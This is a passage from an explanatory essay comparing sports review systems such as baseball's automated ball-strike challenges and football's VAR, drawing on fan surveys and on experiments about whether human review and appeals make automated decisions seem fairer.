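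Catchers gained an average of 40% of the run value available to them from wrong calls, by Baseball Savant's calculation. Jonah Heim, the season's most valuable challenger by its overall measure, gained 14.2 of a possible 26.8 runs, or 53%.

Teams differed as much as players. By May, the Minnesota Twins had made 124 challenges and the Boston Red Sox 63. The Red Sox gained more per challenge than nearly every other team, but they challenged so seldom that they ranked 28th out of 30 in total value compared with expectation. A team that copied Boston to look accurate would lose runs.

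Milwaukee's approach is harder to judge. Its hitters won only 32% of their challenges and its catchers 57%. The newsletter Pebble Hunting saw signs that the team was sensibly saving challenges for its catchers, since a hitter's failed challenge uses up one that a catcher might have used better. Brewer Fanatic, a site about the team, saw a weakness. Umpires had called 90 strikes against Milwaukee's hitters on pitches outside the zone, the sixth-highest total in the league, and the site suggested that the hitters might either fear losing a challenge or be unable to tell which pitches were strikes. The manager, Pat Murphy, said that a player who let an obvious and important mistake go unchallenged was "hurting your club".

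Both accounts could be partly right, since a policy of leaving doubtful pitches to the catchers can also make hitters too reluctant to challenge obviously wrong calls. One hitter, Gary Sánchez, challenged at several times the league's average rate, so whatever the policy was, it was not an order.

Challenging well gives a team a modest advantage. The Los Angeles Dodgers' challenges were worth −8.5 runs over the season, which ranked 26th, and the team still reached the playoffs.

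Teams challenged more often in those playoffs than in the regular season, and batters succeeded more often, according to Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026). Practice is a better explanation than the higher stakes, since it could improve players' judgement as well as their willingness to try. Challenges had already risen from 3.8 a game in March to 4.6 in early June. Higher stakes make every call matter more, but they also make a challenge saved for later worth more. If V and G rise in the same proportion, V/G stays the same, and so does the confidence a player needs.

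### Does silence mean acceptance?

A player who plays on without challenging a call may still think it was wrong. Lee and colleagues point out that the player may have agreed with the umpire, failed to notice an error, or wanted to save the challenge.

The challenge rule makes the third possibility matter in practice. With nobody on base and two out, a batter needs to be 87% sure that the umpire got the first pitch wrong before he challenges, so a batter who is 70% sure should keep quiet even though he thinks the call was probably wrong. Yastrzemski, by contrast, challenged a call that he almost certainly thought was right. The number of challenges is therefore a poor measure of how many calls players disagree with. The same caution applies to appeal rates outside sport, where people may not even know that they can appeal.

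Defector gives a different reason for treating unchallenged calls as settled. A team that fails to correct an umpire's mistake when it can, or has already wasted its challenges, has only itself to blame. Umpires might then accept public correction in return for "a new kind of blamelessness".

This is reasonable when a team has wasted two challenges on obvious strikes. It is less fair to a pitcher whose teammates lost both challenges before he entered the game, or to a batter who could not see that a pitch was an inch outside. The umpire still made the original mistake in each case. A stronger reason for letting such calls stand is that players' representatives helped approve the system, including its limits. They could accept a procedure that leaves some mistakes uncorrected without agreeing that any particular call was right.

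## Why do fans accept some review systems and resist others?

Challenge counts reveal little about what people think of a review system, so surveys are better evidence. Few surveys measure perceived legitimacy directly. Most measure whether fans think a system works well, makes the game more enjoyable or should continue, and a fan can agree with one of these statements but not another.

### What English fans say about VAR

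In May 2026, 59% of Britons who regularly watch the Premier League said VAR had worked badly, but only 18% wanted to abandon it, according to YouGov's *Premier League fans still say VAR is working badly*. RTÉ's *Survey reveals overall negative perception of VAR* reports that, of the 434 adults surveyed, 68% wanted to keep VAR but change how officials use it, and 12% wanted to leave it unchanged. The margin of sampling error is about five points either way for the 59% and about four for the 18%.

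Most of these viewers therefore think that VAR works badly but should be kept. They don't seem to deny that video officials have a place in the game.

The Football Supporters' Association (FSA), which represents fans in England and Wales, got a much harsher answer two months earlier. It surveyed 7,981 fans, according to The Independent's *75% of football fans are against the use of VAR* (2026). The association's press release, reposted as Chelsea Supporters Group's *FSA Survey* (2026), says the survey ran online from 26 February to 23 March. The survey asked fans whether, "taking all things into consideration", they supported the use of VAR in football, and 75.7% said no.

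The wording of the questions explains some of the gap. YouGov's 2020 question on the future of VAR offered three answers: keep it as it is, keep it with changes, or stop using it. The FSA allowed only yes or no, so fans who wanted to keep VAR with changes had to pick one. But wording could explain the whole gap only if about 85% of the YouGov respondents who wanted changes would have answered no to the FSA's question, which seems too many.

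The rest of the difference between the surveys probably comes from who took part. When the FSA surveyed 9,645 fans in spring 2023, 63.3% wanted to scrap VAR. The following year, Cunningham and Smith (2024) reported in *9 out of 10 Premier League viewers want changes to VAR* that 22% of regular viewers wanted to scrap it. Half of the FSA's 2026 respondents went to more than 15 home games in a typical season, and over 6,000 had been in a stadium for a VAR decision that season. They are a small, self-selected part of the Premier League's audience, but VAR's drawbacks affect them more than they affect someone watching at home.

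In August 2024 the Premier League cited an independent survey in which 77% of respondents supported keeping VAR with improvements, according to Planet Sport's *FSA slams Premier League for ignoring fans' VAR concerns* (2024). The Football Supporters' Association (FSA) replied on social media that nobody it knew of had been able to see the study, The Irish News (2024) reported.

In October 2026, Newcastle United Supporters Trust put two questions to its WhatsApp group and got 152 replies from what it calls a self-selecting group. The trust's *FSA x ProRef Meeting at Premier League HQ 26th October 2026* (2026) reports that 75% said VAR interferes in marginal calls and 62% said it misses clear errors. Only two people thought it corrected clear errors without overreaching.

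More than half of the fans complained both that officials intervened in marginal calls and that they left clear errors alone. No change to the standard for reversal can satisfy these fans, because raising it would reduce interventions in marginal calls but leave more clear errors uncorrected, and lowering it would do the opposite. Both complaints would become less common only if officials got better at telling clear errors from doubtful ones.

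The trust also asked respondents to name, in their own words, the one change that would most improve a matchday. About 42 people suggested a time limit and about 38 wanted to scrap VAR. The respondents were plainly unhappy as a group, yet the share who chose abolition was a quarter, which is closer to YouGov's 18% than to the FSA's 75.7%.

Small changes in wording can also make survey results sound more dramatic. theScore's *Survey reveals EPL ticket holders in favor of scrapping VAR* reports that 97% of the FSA's respondents thought VAR had made football less enjoyable. RTÉ describes the 97% as those who rejected the statement that VAR had made it *more* enjoyable. The Independent puts the share who found football less enjoyable at just over 85%, so the rest of the 97% presumably noticed no difference.

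### Before and after VAR arrived

Fans liked the idea of video review before they experienced it. In the FSA's 2017 survey, 74.6% favoured video referees to help with game-changing decisions, according to *Almost two thirds of fans oppose VAR* (Meath Chronicle, 2023). By 2021, only 26% of 33,243 supporters backed VAR, according to *40% of fans, turned off by VAR, likely to attend fewer games* (Free Malaysia Today, 2021). The samples and questions differed, but a fall of almost 50 points is too large for those differences to explain.

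YouGov's surveys of regular viewers show that opinion of VAR was already poor during its first season. *While the VAR chief scored the system a 7/10 recently* reported that 1,396 viewers gave it an average of 4 out of 10. YouGov asked about abolishing VAR in *VAR August 2020* (2020) and the later surveys.

| Regular viewers who said | Early 2020 | August 2020 | October 2023 | June 2024 | May 2026 |
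|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR works badly | 60% | – | 49% | 59% | 59% |
| It makes matches less enjoyable | About 67% | – | 54% | 68% | 72% |
| Stop using it entirely | – | 16% | – | 22% | 18% |

These figures do not follow the number of mistakes. Ratings fell by ten points between October 2023 and June 2024, although the Premier League's incidents panel counted fewer VAR errors in 2023–24 than in the season before. They do not simply follow scandals either. The higher October rating came in the period when VAR had wrongly let an offside call stand against Liverpool at Tottenham, one of its most notorious failures.

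Many fans do not believe that VAR has made refereeing more accurate. According to theScore, more than 70% of respondents to the FSA's 2026 survey disagreed that it had. By the panel's judgements, however, VAR cut errors in key decisions by about 60% in 2025–26. Football is therefore a weak example of people rejecting a system that they know to be more accurate.

### Baseball's polls are less glowing than its reputation

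MLB surveyed fans in 2024 about three ways of calling balls and strikes. Wang and colleagues, who saw the league's documents, report that 47% preferred challenges, 30% preferred umpires alone and 23% wanted full automation. Among players and coaches, the figures were 54%, 38% and 8%. According to Michigan Public (2025), the second group was players and field staff in Triple-A, the top minor league, where both automated formats had been in use. They knew the systems well, but most were not major leaguers.

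Seventy percent of fans wanted technology to have some role, and 77% wanted the umpire to make the first call. Challenges were the only option consistent with both majority views.

Independent polls found less enthusiasm. The Seton Hall Sports Poll surveyed 1,536 American adults on 5–9 March 2026, just before the ABS system's first season. *Strong Support for World Baseball Classic and 2026 MLB Season* (2026) reports that 42% of MLB fans looked forward to the system, compared with 45% the previous October, and that 73% accepted human error as part of umpiring. Before answering in March, respondents read that broadcasts would run nine seconds late to stop teams getting outside help with challenges, which may have put some respondents off.

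Earlier polls had asked about the more radical idea of replacing umpires with ABS. Seton Hall Sports Poll's *Major League Baseball Popularity Grows for the New Season* (2025) reports that support for this among MLB fans fell from 52% in 2023 to 47% in 2025. A survey by Talker Research found that 38% of Americans supported the new system, while 54% said it would make little difference to how much they watched.

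All these polls were taken before the season or in its first weeks, and the evidence about how fans felt later is mostly anecdotal. MLB's commissioner, Rob Manfred, who has an obvious interest in praising the system, told Front Office Sports (2026) that its popularity had surprised him and that everyone in the ballpark was "glued to the jumbotron" during a challenge. Players at the All-Star Game in July were also mostly positive, according to KTOP-AM's *MLB stars praise ABS for more than just accuracy* (2026). The Toronto pitcher Dylan Cease called it entertaining, though he admitted that he likes it only when the ruling favours him. Someone less happy with the system, in another Front Office Sports article (2026), called it "just a weird game we're playing now".

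The contrast between baseball and football is probably real, since 72% of fans in MLB's 2025 trial said challenges improved the game, while 72% of viewers polled by YouGov said VAR made football less enjoyable. But the first figure comes from MLB, which was testing the system, and the second from an outside pollster, and nobody seems to have asked both sets of fans the same question.

### Do fans object to the delay?

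Newcastle's supporters complain most about how long decisions take. In the trust's summer 2026 survey, 95% were dissatisfied with the time taken and 67% with the accuracy of decisions.

Yet shorter delays have not made VAR more popular. The average delay per match fell from 64 seconds in 2023–24 to under 50 in each of the next two seasons, but 59% of YouGov respondents said VAR worked badly both before and after the drop. Small samples could have missed a modest improvement, and the panel counted more VAR errors in 2025–26 than the year before, which may have offset any gain from speed. Still, if average delay were the main complaint, a cut of that size should have improved the poll results.

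The average delay may be the wrong measure of how fans experience reviews. The league told the trust that delays averaged 37 seconds in the autumn of 2026, and most of the time limits members had proposed were between 30 and 60 seconds. The trust concluded that fans remember the very long checks, and asked what share of checks take more than a minute. The league objected to a strict cap because a penalty decision that also involves an offside might take 33 seconds to get right, and a 30-second limit would prevent the correct decision.

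Baseball supports this interpretation. Its challenges take up more of a game than VAR does, but each is over within seconds, and fans may mind a wait less when they know when it will end.

### Is it that some questions have no measurable answer?

In the same FSA survey in which English fans rejected VAR, 93% of respondents supported goal-line technology, which uses cameras to show the referee almost instantly whether the ball has crossed the line. So these fans do not object to using machines, even when a machine contradicts a referee.

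It is tempting to conclude that people accept technology when there is a fact to measure and resist it when there is only an opinion. Offside is a good test of that idea, since it is largely a matter of measurement but VAR handles it slowly, often after a goal. Cunningham and Smith asked viewers in 2024 how well VAR dealt with different decisions:

| Decision | Well | Badly |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the ball crossed the goal line | 39% | 9% |
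| Offside | 24% | 23% |
| Penalties | 25% | 24% |
| Straight red cards | 25% | 23% |

In the FSA's 2026 survey, more than half of fans wanted to end reviews of offsides that lead to goals. These reviews were no more popular than reviews of penalties, which depend heavily on judgement, so a measurable answer is evidently not enough to make a review popular.

Two things weaken the test. About half of the viewers YouGov surveyed had no opinion on each type of decision. The offside measurement is also open to doubt, because officials must choose the video frame in which the pass was made. Fans who see an attacker ruled offside by a toe may not believe that the margin was really measured.

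### Does VAR spoil the celebration?

Goal-line technology also differs from an offside review because it settles the matter before the crowd has finished celebrating. In the FSA survey, 91.7% of fans agreed that VAR had removed the spontaneous joy of goal celebrations. Fans tend to agree with survey statements, and this one was strongly worded, but the figure is among the highest in any of the surveys.

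Red-card reviews are a partial test of whether fans object to VAR because it spoils celebrations, since these reviews rarely cancel one. In May 2026, just over half of the viewers YouGov surveyed thought VAR had handled red-card fouls poorly, compared with nearly six in ten for penalties. If spoiled celebrations were the only problem, red-card reviews should have been fairly popular. Losing a goal probably makes a review more painful, but it probably isn't why fans think the reviewers do their job badly.

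This problem is rare in baseball because most challenged pitches change the count from, say, one strike to two, which few fans celebrate. When a challenge does reverse the last out of a game, the crowd has waited only a few seconds.

### Does it matter who can ask for a review?

The clearest comparison in either sport comes from Triple-A baseball, where players experienced both full automation and a challenge format with the same kind of cameras. Under full automation, the system called every pitch, so correcting a mistake didn't depend on anyone challenging it, and nobody had to wait for a replay. Players still preferred the challenge format by almost seven to one, even though it corrected fewer mistakes and took longer.

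Players had professional reasons to prefer challenges to full automation. Catchers practise "framing", catching a borderline pitch so smoothly that the umpire calls it a strike, and full automation would make that skill useless. Challenges preserve it and add the skill of judging when to challenge. Players at the All-Star Game told reporters that they enjoyed this extra contest. League executives told Wang and colleagues that some umpires, by contrast, would prefer full automation, because then nobody would examine each of their calls in public.

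Under the challenge format, a human makes the first call and the players decide when to question it, so the comparison cannot show which of these features explains the format's appeal.

Football fans are less sure about challenges. In the FSA survey, 47% liked the idea of a challenge system and 43% did not. The press release describes it as a system that would limit VAR interventions per game, so some supporters may have wanted fewer reviews and cared little about who asked for them. The NFL's pass-interference trial suggests that letting teams start a review does little good if they cannot predict the answer. Coaches in the trial could challenge calls but complained that they had no clear standard to go by.

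### Hidden discussions

During a VAR check, people in the stadium cannot hear the officials or see what they are looking at. Cunningham and Smith found that 82% of viewers in 2024 wanted to see the footage at the same time as the VAR, and 79% wanted to hear the officials' conversation. A time limit was less popular, at 74%.

The Newcastle survey suggests that better information would help only somewhat. Television viewers get replays and commentary and wait in more comfort than fans in the stadium, yet 78% of the trust's respondents were unhappy with VAR's effect on watching at home, compared with 83% for the stadium. If replays and comfort together account for only five percentage points, not seeing the footage is unlikely to be these supporters' main complaint. But television viewers cannot hear the officials live either, so the survey doesn't test the effect of the openness that most people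 said they wanted.

### A promise to get everything right

Defector argues that VAR's main selling point is the promise to get everything right, which is supposed to justify the delays and fussy rulings. On this account, fans would forgive a referee's mistake but not the same mistake made by someone who has watched the play in slow motion. The collapse in support between 2017 and 2021 fits this explanation well, but it fits equally well with the view that fans were right to like the idea of VAR and to dislike how it turned out.

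The Premier League tells its officials to step in only for clear mistakes, and its spokesman boasted to The Independent that VAR intervenes almost twice as often in the Champions League. The Newcastle trust's report concludes that some finely balanced calls should stand. It also notes that the league accepts VAR will never be perfect but still puts a strong emphasis on accuracy. A league that promotes a review system for its accuracy will find it hard to persuade fans to accept the errors it deliberately leaves uncorrected.

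Baseball made a similar promise and mostly appears to have kept it. One fan told Wang and colleagues that the system was "a robot god" that shows what is right when two people are arguing. The system's reading is also the official answer, so spectators almost never see it proved wrong. Football reviewers' decisions are easier to dispute because viewers at home have the same footage and can judge it for themselves.

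Fans want a review system when they can see referees' mistakes, but they question its purpose if the reviewers make visible mistakes too. American broadcasters began drawing a strike zone on the screen in 2001, and a fan website, Umpire Scorecards, now rates every umpire after every game. In 2025 umpires' accuracy ranged from 91% to 96%. By the time Major League Baseball introduced challenges, viewers had spent a quarter of a century watching umpires miss pitches. Television replays also showed football fans their referees' mistakes, and 74.6% of fans wanted video referees as a result.

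### Which comparisons can separate the explanations?

Each of the seven explanations discussed here can be present or absent in a review system, which gives 128 possible combinations. Professional sport provides about half a dozen of them, and the popular features tend to occur together.

| Comparison | What it helps to rule out | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-line technology and VAR | A general dislike of technology | Speed, measurement and uninterrupted celebration |
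| Goal-line technology and offside reviews | Measurement as a sufficient explanation | Speed and celebration |
| Full automation and challenges in Triple-A | Accuracy and delay as the players' main concerns | The human first call and the players' right to ask |
| VAR before and after faster checks | Average delay as the main cause | Long delays, errors and new announcements |
| MLB challenges and VAR | Total delay as the main cause | Almost everything else |

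Adding tennis would not help much, because Hawk-Eye review was quick, measured and started by the players, as in baseball. If fans like both, any of those features could be the reason. A more useful case would be a quick, open review of subjective fouls, or a slow, player-requested review of something measurable. Cricket comes close to the second. Rugby union comes close to the first, because its broadcasts carry the conversation between the referee and the video official, but its reviews are slow. Asking followers of football, cricket and rugby the same questions would be more useful than another poll of football fans alone.

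On the evidence so far, fans seem to tolerate reviews that are short, end with an answer they can check, and leave the biggest moments of the match alone. No single one of these features explains the survey results, and how much each matters is unknown.

### Seven years of asking

MLB and football also differ in how they introduced their systems. MLB began with full automation in 2019, added challenges in 2022 and kept only challenges in its 2024 trials. Michigan Public reports that officials gathered feedback from players, umpires and fans during this period, and lowered the automated strike zone after players said it was taller than they expected. Manfred said in Sports Illustrated's *Is Rob Manfred Actually Right About MLB Fans' Biggest Complaints?* that the league had based the change on fan polling. He told an earlier conference that the league was following the method it had used for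 the pitch clock, a 2023 rule that limits the time between pitches.

MLB gave up the version that would have corrected the most errors because the people using it preferred another, so consultation changed the outcome. But its effect on acceptance is hard to measure, because players got both a say and a system they liked better. They might have liked the final version just as much if MLB had chosen it without consulting them.

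Football also took its time, testing VAR for two years before IFAB wrote it into the laws in 2018. But its fans had no rival version to choose from, and their complaints since have led mostly to adjustments. The FSA's Thomas Concannon said that the 2026 survey found the same concerns as the one five years earlier.

### Who gets a vote?

Premier League clubs decide whether the league keeps VAR. Wolverhampton Wanderers proposed abolishing it in June 2024 and needed 14 of the 20 clubs to agree, but every other club voted to keep it. Cunningham and Smith's poll, taken just before the vote, suggests that most viewers would also have voted to keep it, since 74% wanted VAR in some form. By contrast, most of the fans in the FSA's 2023 survey would have supported abolition.

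Sweden reached the opposite result in the same year. Members hold the majority of votes in Swedish clubs, and many of them instructed their boards to oppose VAR. After 18 of the 32 clubs in the top two divisions opposed it, the national association dropped its plans.

Norway adopted VAR in 2023. Supporters protested by throwing fish cakes and tennis balls onto the pitch, which led the referee to abandon a match in July 2024. In January 2025, 19 of the 32 clubs in the top two divisions recommended abolishing the system. The national federation's congress, where amateur clubs and regional bodies also have votes, kept it in March by 321 votes to 129.

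Both Norwegian votes on VAR were proper votes, but their results differed because different people took part. The professional clubs could say that they had to live with VAR every week, while the congress could say that it governed the whole sport. Consent to a review procedure therefore depends on first settling who is bound by it, and a majority vote does not mean that the supporters who lost have consented.

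In Sweden and Norway, where ordinary members could instruct their clubs, most clubs opposed VAR. This is also evidence against the idea that only a noisy minority dislikes it. However, club members are probably more like the FSA's matchgoers than YouGov's television viewers.

### India's veto

In cricket, both countries' boards usually had to agree to use player reviews, so either could refuse them for both teams. India took part in the first trial, in a 2008 series in Sri Lanka, and did much worse with the reviews than its hosts. For most of the next eight years, its board refused to use the system in series against other countries, which left its opponents without reviews too. The board argued that the ball-tracking predictions were not reliable enough. India accepted the system, at first on a trial basis, for England's visit in November 2016, after the technology had improved.

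The board's technical objection was reasonable, because the software has to estimate where the ball would have gone. But the board's bad experience in Sri Lanka may have mattered just as much. Dylan Cease's remark about liking reviews that go his way applies to cricket boards too, and we can't tell from the record how much each motive mattered.

A veto gives much stronger evidence of consent than a survey does, because a party that could have refused and did not has agreed. But using a veto can also harm people who had no part in the decision. For eight years, umpires' mistakes stood in India's matches that reviews would have corrected in matches between other countries, and India's opponents suffered from a choice they had not made.

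### Explaining the decision

English referees now announce the result of some reviews over the stadium loudspeakers. In the FSA's 2026 survey, 58% of fans wanted to keep these announcements, making them one of the few popular features of VAR. But just over 75% said the reasons for using VAR were still unclear in the stadium. An announcement comes after the decision and usually gives the ruling in a sentence, so fans still don't know what the officials are checking during the review.

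The Premier League told the Newcastle trust that IFAB's rules prevent leagues from publishing the officials' audio during a match. The league is lobbying for permission to explain more to the crowd, and in the meantime it posts the officials' reasons on social media. Those posts reach viewers at home more easily than fans in the stadium, who have the worse view of what is going on.

Better explanations should reduce confusion, but they won't necessarily make fans accept decisions. A fan who hears that the VAR found "no clear and obvious error" may understand the explanation and still think the referee got it wrong. Some fans who are confused by the system may oppose it once they understand it.

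### Does publishing mistakes raise trust?

Since August 2026 the Premier League has published its incidents panel's findings every week. Before then, according to *La Premier League abre la "caja negra" del arbitraje* (Scime, 2026), it shared them with clubs and refereeing officials but kept the full reasoning private, although BBC Sport regularly obtained the results. The league is also releasing officials' comments on selected decisions, and footage and sound from a camera the referee wears. These changes do not affect what VAR can review.

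The effect of the error list on trust should depend on what people believed before reading it. The panel counted 25 VAR errors in 2025–26. A supporter who expected one every weekend, or 38 over the season, should be pleasantly surprised. Another who took the promise of accuracy at face value might have expected two or three, and will think worse of the system. Since most of the FSA's respondents don't believe that VAR has improved accuracy, the first group may be larger than the league assumes.

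Publishing mistakes can also make the league more believable on other matters, because an organisation that admits its errors has less reason to exaggerate its successes. For example, the Premier League's claim that VAR makes around 100 correct changes a season is easier to accept when the league also lists the failures. However, the panel is not fully independent, because the Premier League and the refereeing body each have a seat on it.

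Supporters are likely to be annoyed when the panel rules that a referee wrongly denied their team a penalty but that the VAR was right not to intervene. The league can say that the high threshold for intervention is working as intended, but the supporters are officially being told that their team was wronged and that the review system did not fail. Narrow votes raise another difficulty, because supporters who disagree with a 3–2 ruling learn that two experts shared their view.

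Baseball suggests that officials can keep their legitimacy when their errors are public. Anyone can look up an umpire's missed calls, yet in March 2026 73% of MLB fans said they accepted human error. Accepting error is not the same as trusting umpires, though, and fans may have been tolerant before the data existed. Hiding a mistake can do more damage than disclosing it, as the Korean umpires found when a microphone picked them up agreeing on a false story.

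No evidence yet compares English football fans' opinions before and after the weekly reports began. The Newcastle trust welcomed the reports, but its October poll did not cover them, and its members had been unhappy with VAR's accuracy before publication began. Repeating the summer survey in 2027 would show whether opinion had changed, but not why, because results, refereeing and delays will also have changed.

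An experiment could provide better evidence. A pollster could show half of a sample the panel's findings for a recent weekend and the other half only the match results, then ask everyone how much they trusted the officials and how many errors they thought VAR made in a season. The pollster should compare the two halves separately among supporters whose team had suffered from an admitted mistake, supporters whose team had gained from one, and everyone else. If the findings raised trust among neutrals but lowered it among supporters whose team had suffered, the overall average would hide both effects, and the league would have to decide whose trust it wanted to win.

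## Do people accept automated decisions more readily when a human can review them?

In experiments, people usually accept automated decisions more readily when a human can review them, but the effect is modest and depends on what the human does. People rate a decision as fairer when an official studies every case and also reads the algorithm's analysis, and they see a bad result as more legitimate when they are offered an appeal. Telling people only that somebody oversees the system has little effect, and in one survey it lowered their ratings.

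Most of these experiments use vignettes, short written scenarios in which researchers change one detail at a time. This makes it easier to separate the effects of each feature than in sport, where the popular features tend to occur together. But the participants were judging imaginary decisions that had no consequences for them.

### Voice, neutrality, respect and care

Psychologists who study procedural justice argue that people judge a decision partly by how the decision-maker reached it. People want a chance to put their side, which researchers call voice, and a neutral decision-maker who treats them with respect and takes care over the facts. According to *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022), litigants who think a procedure was fair are more likely to recognise the court's authority and accept its ruling.

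Researchers explain the appeal of voice in two ways. In an influential 1975 book, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker stressed control, since someone who can present evidence may change the result. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler added that a hearing shows people that the authority regards them as members of the community whose views count. In a 1990 experiment by Lind and colleagues, voice made a procedure seem fairer even when it came too late to affect the decision (cited in Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*).

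If Thibaut and Walker's explanation were complete, people would value a review only because it might correct mistakes. Lind and Tyler's account implies that people could value a review even if it corrected no mistakes.

Voice can also make a procedure seem less fair. People need to feel that someone listened, and Chen and colleagues cite a 2002 study in which speaking up had this effect on people who had little hope of influencing the result.

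The theory suggests that people should accept automated decisions more readily when they can appeal them than when a human signs off on them. Both may make decisions more careful, but only an appeal gives the affected person a say.

### Winning matters more

The main objection to procedural justice theory is that people mostly care about getting the result they wanted. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) supports this objection with an experiment in which participants were told that an algorithm had passed or failed them, though the researchers had assigned the results at random. Those who failed rated the process about one point less fair on a seven-point scale. Disclosing that the algorithm's error rates were very biased lowered ratings by less.

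Martin and Waldman found something similar in nine surveys of Americans, who rated the legitimacy of companies' decisions from −100 to +100. When only the type of decision and its result varied, a bad result lowered the rating by 43.9 points. The result mattered more for trivial decisions, such as which songs an app suggests, than for hiring or insurance claims. The researchers suggest that people expect a computer to get the easy decisions right.

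Procedure may still matter a great deal to the people who lose. Wang and colleagues cite a 1996 review by Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld, which found that fair procedures carry most weight with people whose results are unfavourable. Martin and Waldman's ratings fit this pattern:

| | No safeguard mentioned | Appeal available |
|---|---|---|
| Good result | 33.2 | 35.8 |
| Bad result | −4.1 | 17.9 |

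An appeal halved the gap in ratings between good and bad results, almost entirely by raising the ratings of bad ones, since people who get the job have no reason to appeal.

The 22-point gain is probably an overestimate, however, because the two columns appear to come from separate surveys, one of which mentioned no safeguards. In the survey that varied both results and safeguards, averaging over good and bad results, an appeal scored only 8.3 points higher than a simple notice that a computer had made the decision.

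An appeal also did not make people accept a decision they found offensive. When the program had partly relied on a person's race, ratings of bad results averaged −43.6 without an appeal and −33.2 with one. Ratings stayed well below zero even for good results.

### How much human involvement is enough?

*Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) tested four degrees of human involvement on 1,598 people in the United States. Each participant read three scenarios with the same degree of human involvement: police choosing an area in which to search everyone for weapons, a school selecting students, and officials deciding where to place refugees. Participants did not learn how any case turned out.

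| Who decides | Average fairness rating (1–7) |
|---|---|
| A person who reads the algorithm's analysis and always does their own | 5.20 |
| A person alone | 4.89 |
| A person who usually relies on the algorithm and only sometimes does their own analysis | 4.84 |
| The algorithm, which nobody can override | 4.64 |

Compared with full automation, people rated the process 0.20 points fairer when a person had the final say and analysed some of the cases, and another 0.36 points fairer when that person analysed every case. The arrangement people considered fairest therefore saves officials little work, because they must analyse every case themselves and also read the algorithm's analysis.

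Participants rated a person working alone and one who usually followed the machine almost equally, and the difference of 0.05 points could easily be due to chance. Even full automation scored above the midpoint of the scale, so these participants did not reject it outright.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach adjusted their results for how accurate participants thought each procedure was. The advantage of a machine with the fullest human involvement over a person deciding alone fell from 0.25 to 0.11 points, while the penalty for full automation fell only from 0.25 to 0.21. People seem to like the combination largely because they expect it to get more decisions right, but they have other reasons for disliking a machine that nobody can overrule.

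### Human judges and AI judges

Chen and colleagues compared human judges with AI judges, but did not test human review of a machine's decisions. Their first experiment, in 2020, had 1,710 American participants. Each read about a man who was refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The vignettes described the human and the algorithm as equally expert, but participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair on a seven-point scale. In a second experiment, which had 5,086 participants and used only the bail case, the gap was 0.58 points.

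A hearing raised the ratings by about 0.3 points in both experiments, and so did a decision that John could follow step by step. There was no clear evidence that either helped human judges more than AI judges, even though John's hearing before the AI judge meant talking to a computer that transcribed his words.

Together, a hearing and a clear decision raised perceived fairness by about as much as having a human judge instead of an AI. An AI judge that offered both could therefore seem as fair as a human judge who offered neither, though a human judge who offered both would still seem fairer.

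The researchers also asked participants how accurate and thorough the judge was, whether the judge understood John, and whether John would feel he had had his say. Differences in perceived accuracy accounted for 29% of the fairness gap, thoroughness for 27%, understanding for 12% and voice for 2%. These shares assume that nothing else influenced both these answers and the fairness ratings, a strong assumption that the researchers could not test. If the shares are roughly right, much of the preference for human judges rests on a belief that they are more accurate, and it could weaken if people saw figures showing that the machine made fewer mistakes.

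### Reasons can do some of the same work

Explaining automated decisions also makes them more acceptable, and it takes less work than human review. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people in Germany official letters about a refugee's request to move, a daycare place and a university application. Some letters carried an official's signature, while others stated that the decision was fully automated.

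The letters also varied in how much they explained. In the daycare case, some mothers were given no reason for the refusal, some were told only that the office had followed the "applicable regulations", and others were given the general criteria. The most specific letters explained that the chosen centres had no free places, or that the mother could have had an offer if she had considered centres further from home.

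Participants rated automated decisions at least 0.47 points less fair than human ones on a seven-point scale when the decisions came with no reason or a general one. The gap shrank to about 0.2 points when the reason was specific. Henning and Langenbach estimate that an automated decision with a specific explanation of its cause scored about 0.6 points higher than an unexplained human decision.

An explanation can help someone find a mistake, though it does not correct it. A mother who reads that a centre is full can check whether it is. Without that information, she would not know what to dispute in an appeal, and she might not appeal at all.

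### An appeal or an overseer?

Four of Martin and Waldman's surveys compared safeguards with a simple notice that a computer had made the decision. An appeal to a review board scored significantly higher than the notice in two of them. Human oversight did not differ significantly from the notice in three surveys and scored 6.5 points lower in the fourth.

The wording may explain why. Participants read that the organisation had hired a professional to oversee the automated decision, but not that this person would look at the case or could change the result. Some may have taken the oversight as a sign that the system needed it, though the surveys included no question about this.

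Wang and colleagues cite other research on lending that also suggests human oversight does little to make decisions more acceptable. In a 2023 experiment by Mireia Yurrita and colleagues, adding a human supervisor did not make a loan decision seem fairer. Henrietta Lyons and colleagues (2022) found that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

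Wang and colleagues' own experiment seems to contradict these results, because human involvement mattered more to their participants than an appeal did. They asked each of 1,919 American job seekers to choose eight times between two hiring systems with randomly assigned features. The table shows how much each change raised the probability that someone would choose a system.

| Change to the hiring system | Rise in probability of being chosen |
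|---|---|
| It wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 percentage points |
| A human makes the final decision, instead of AI alone | 27.2 points |
| Rejected applicants can have a human look again | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 points |

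The difference probably comes from the human's role. In the hiring experiment, the human decided who got the job, whereas Martin and Waldman's professional only oversaw the process. The common phrase "human in the loop" covers both arrangements, even though the distinction matters to the people affected.

### Do people want an appeal because it corrects errors?

The hiring experiment also tested the two explanations of why people value procedure. Suppose that 100 qualified people apply for jobs and an appeal reverses half of the system's wrongful rejections. The appeal reverses five rejections if the system wrongly rejects 10 people, and 15 if it wrongly rejects 30. An applicant who cares only about correcting mistakes should therefore value the appeal about three times as much in the second case.

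The job seekers valued an appeal almost equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. The 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within three percentage points of zero. The advantage of having a human decide did not grow with the error rate either. It was 28.5 points at the 10% error rate and 23.9 points at the 30% rate.

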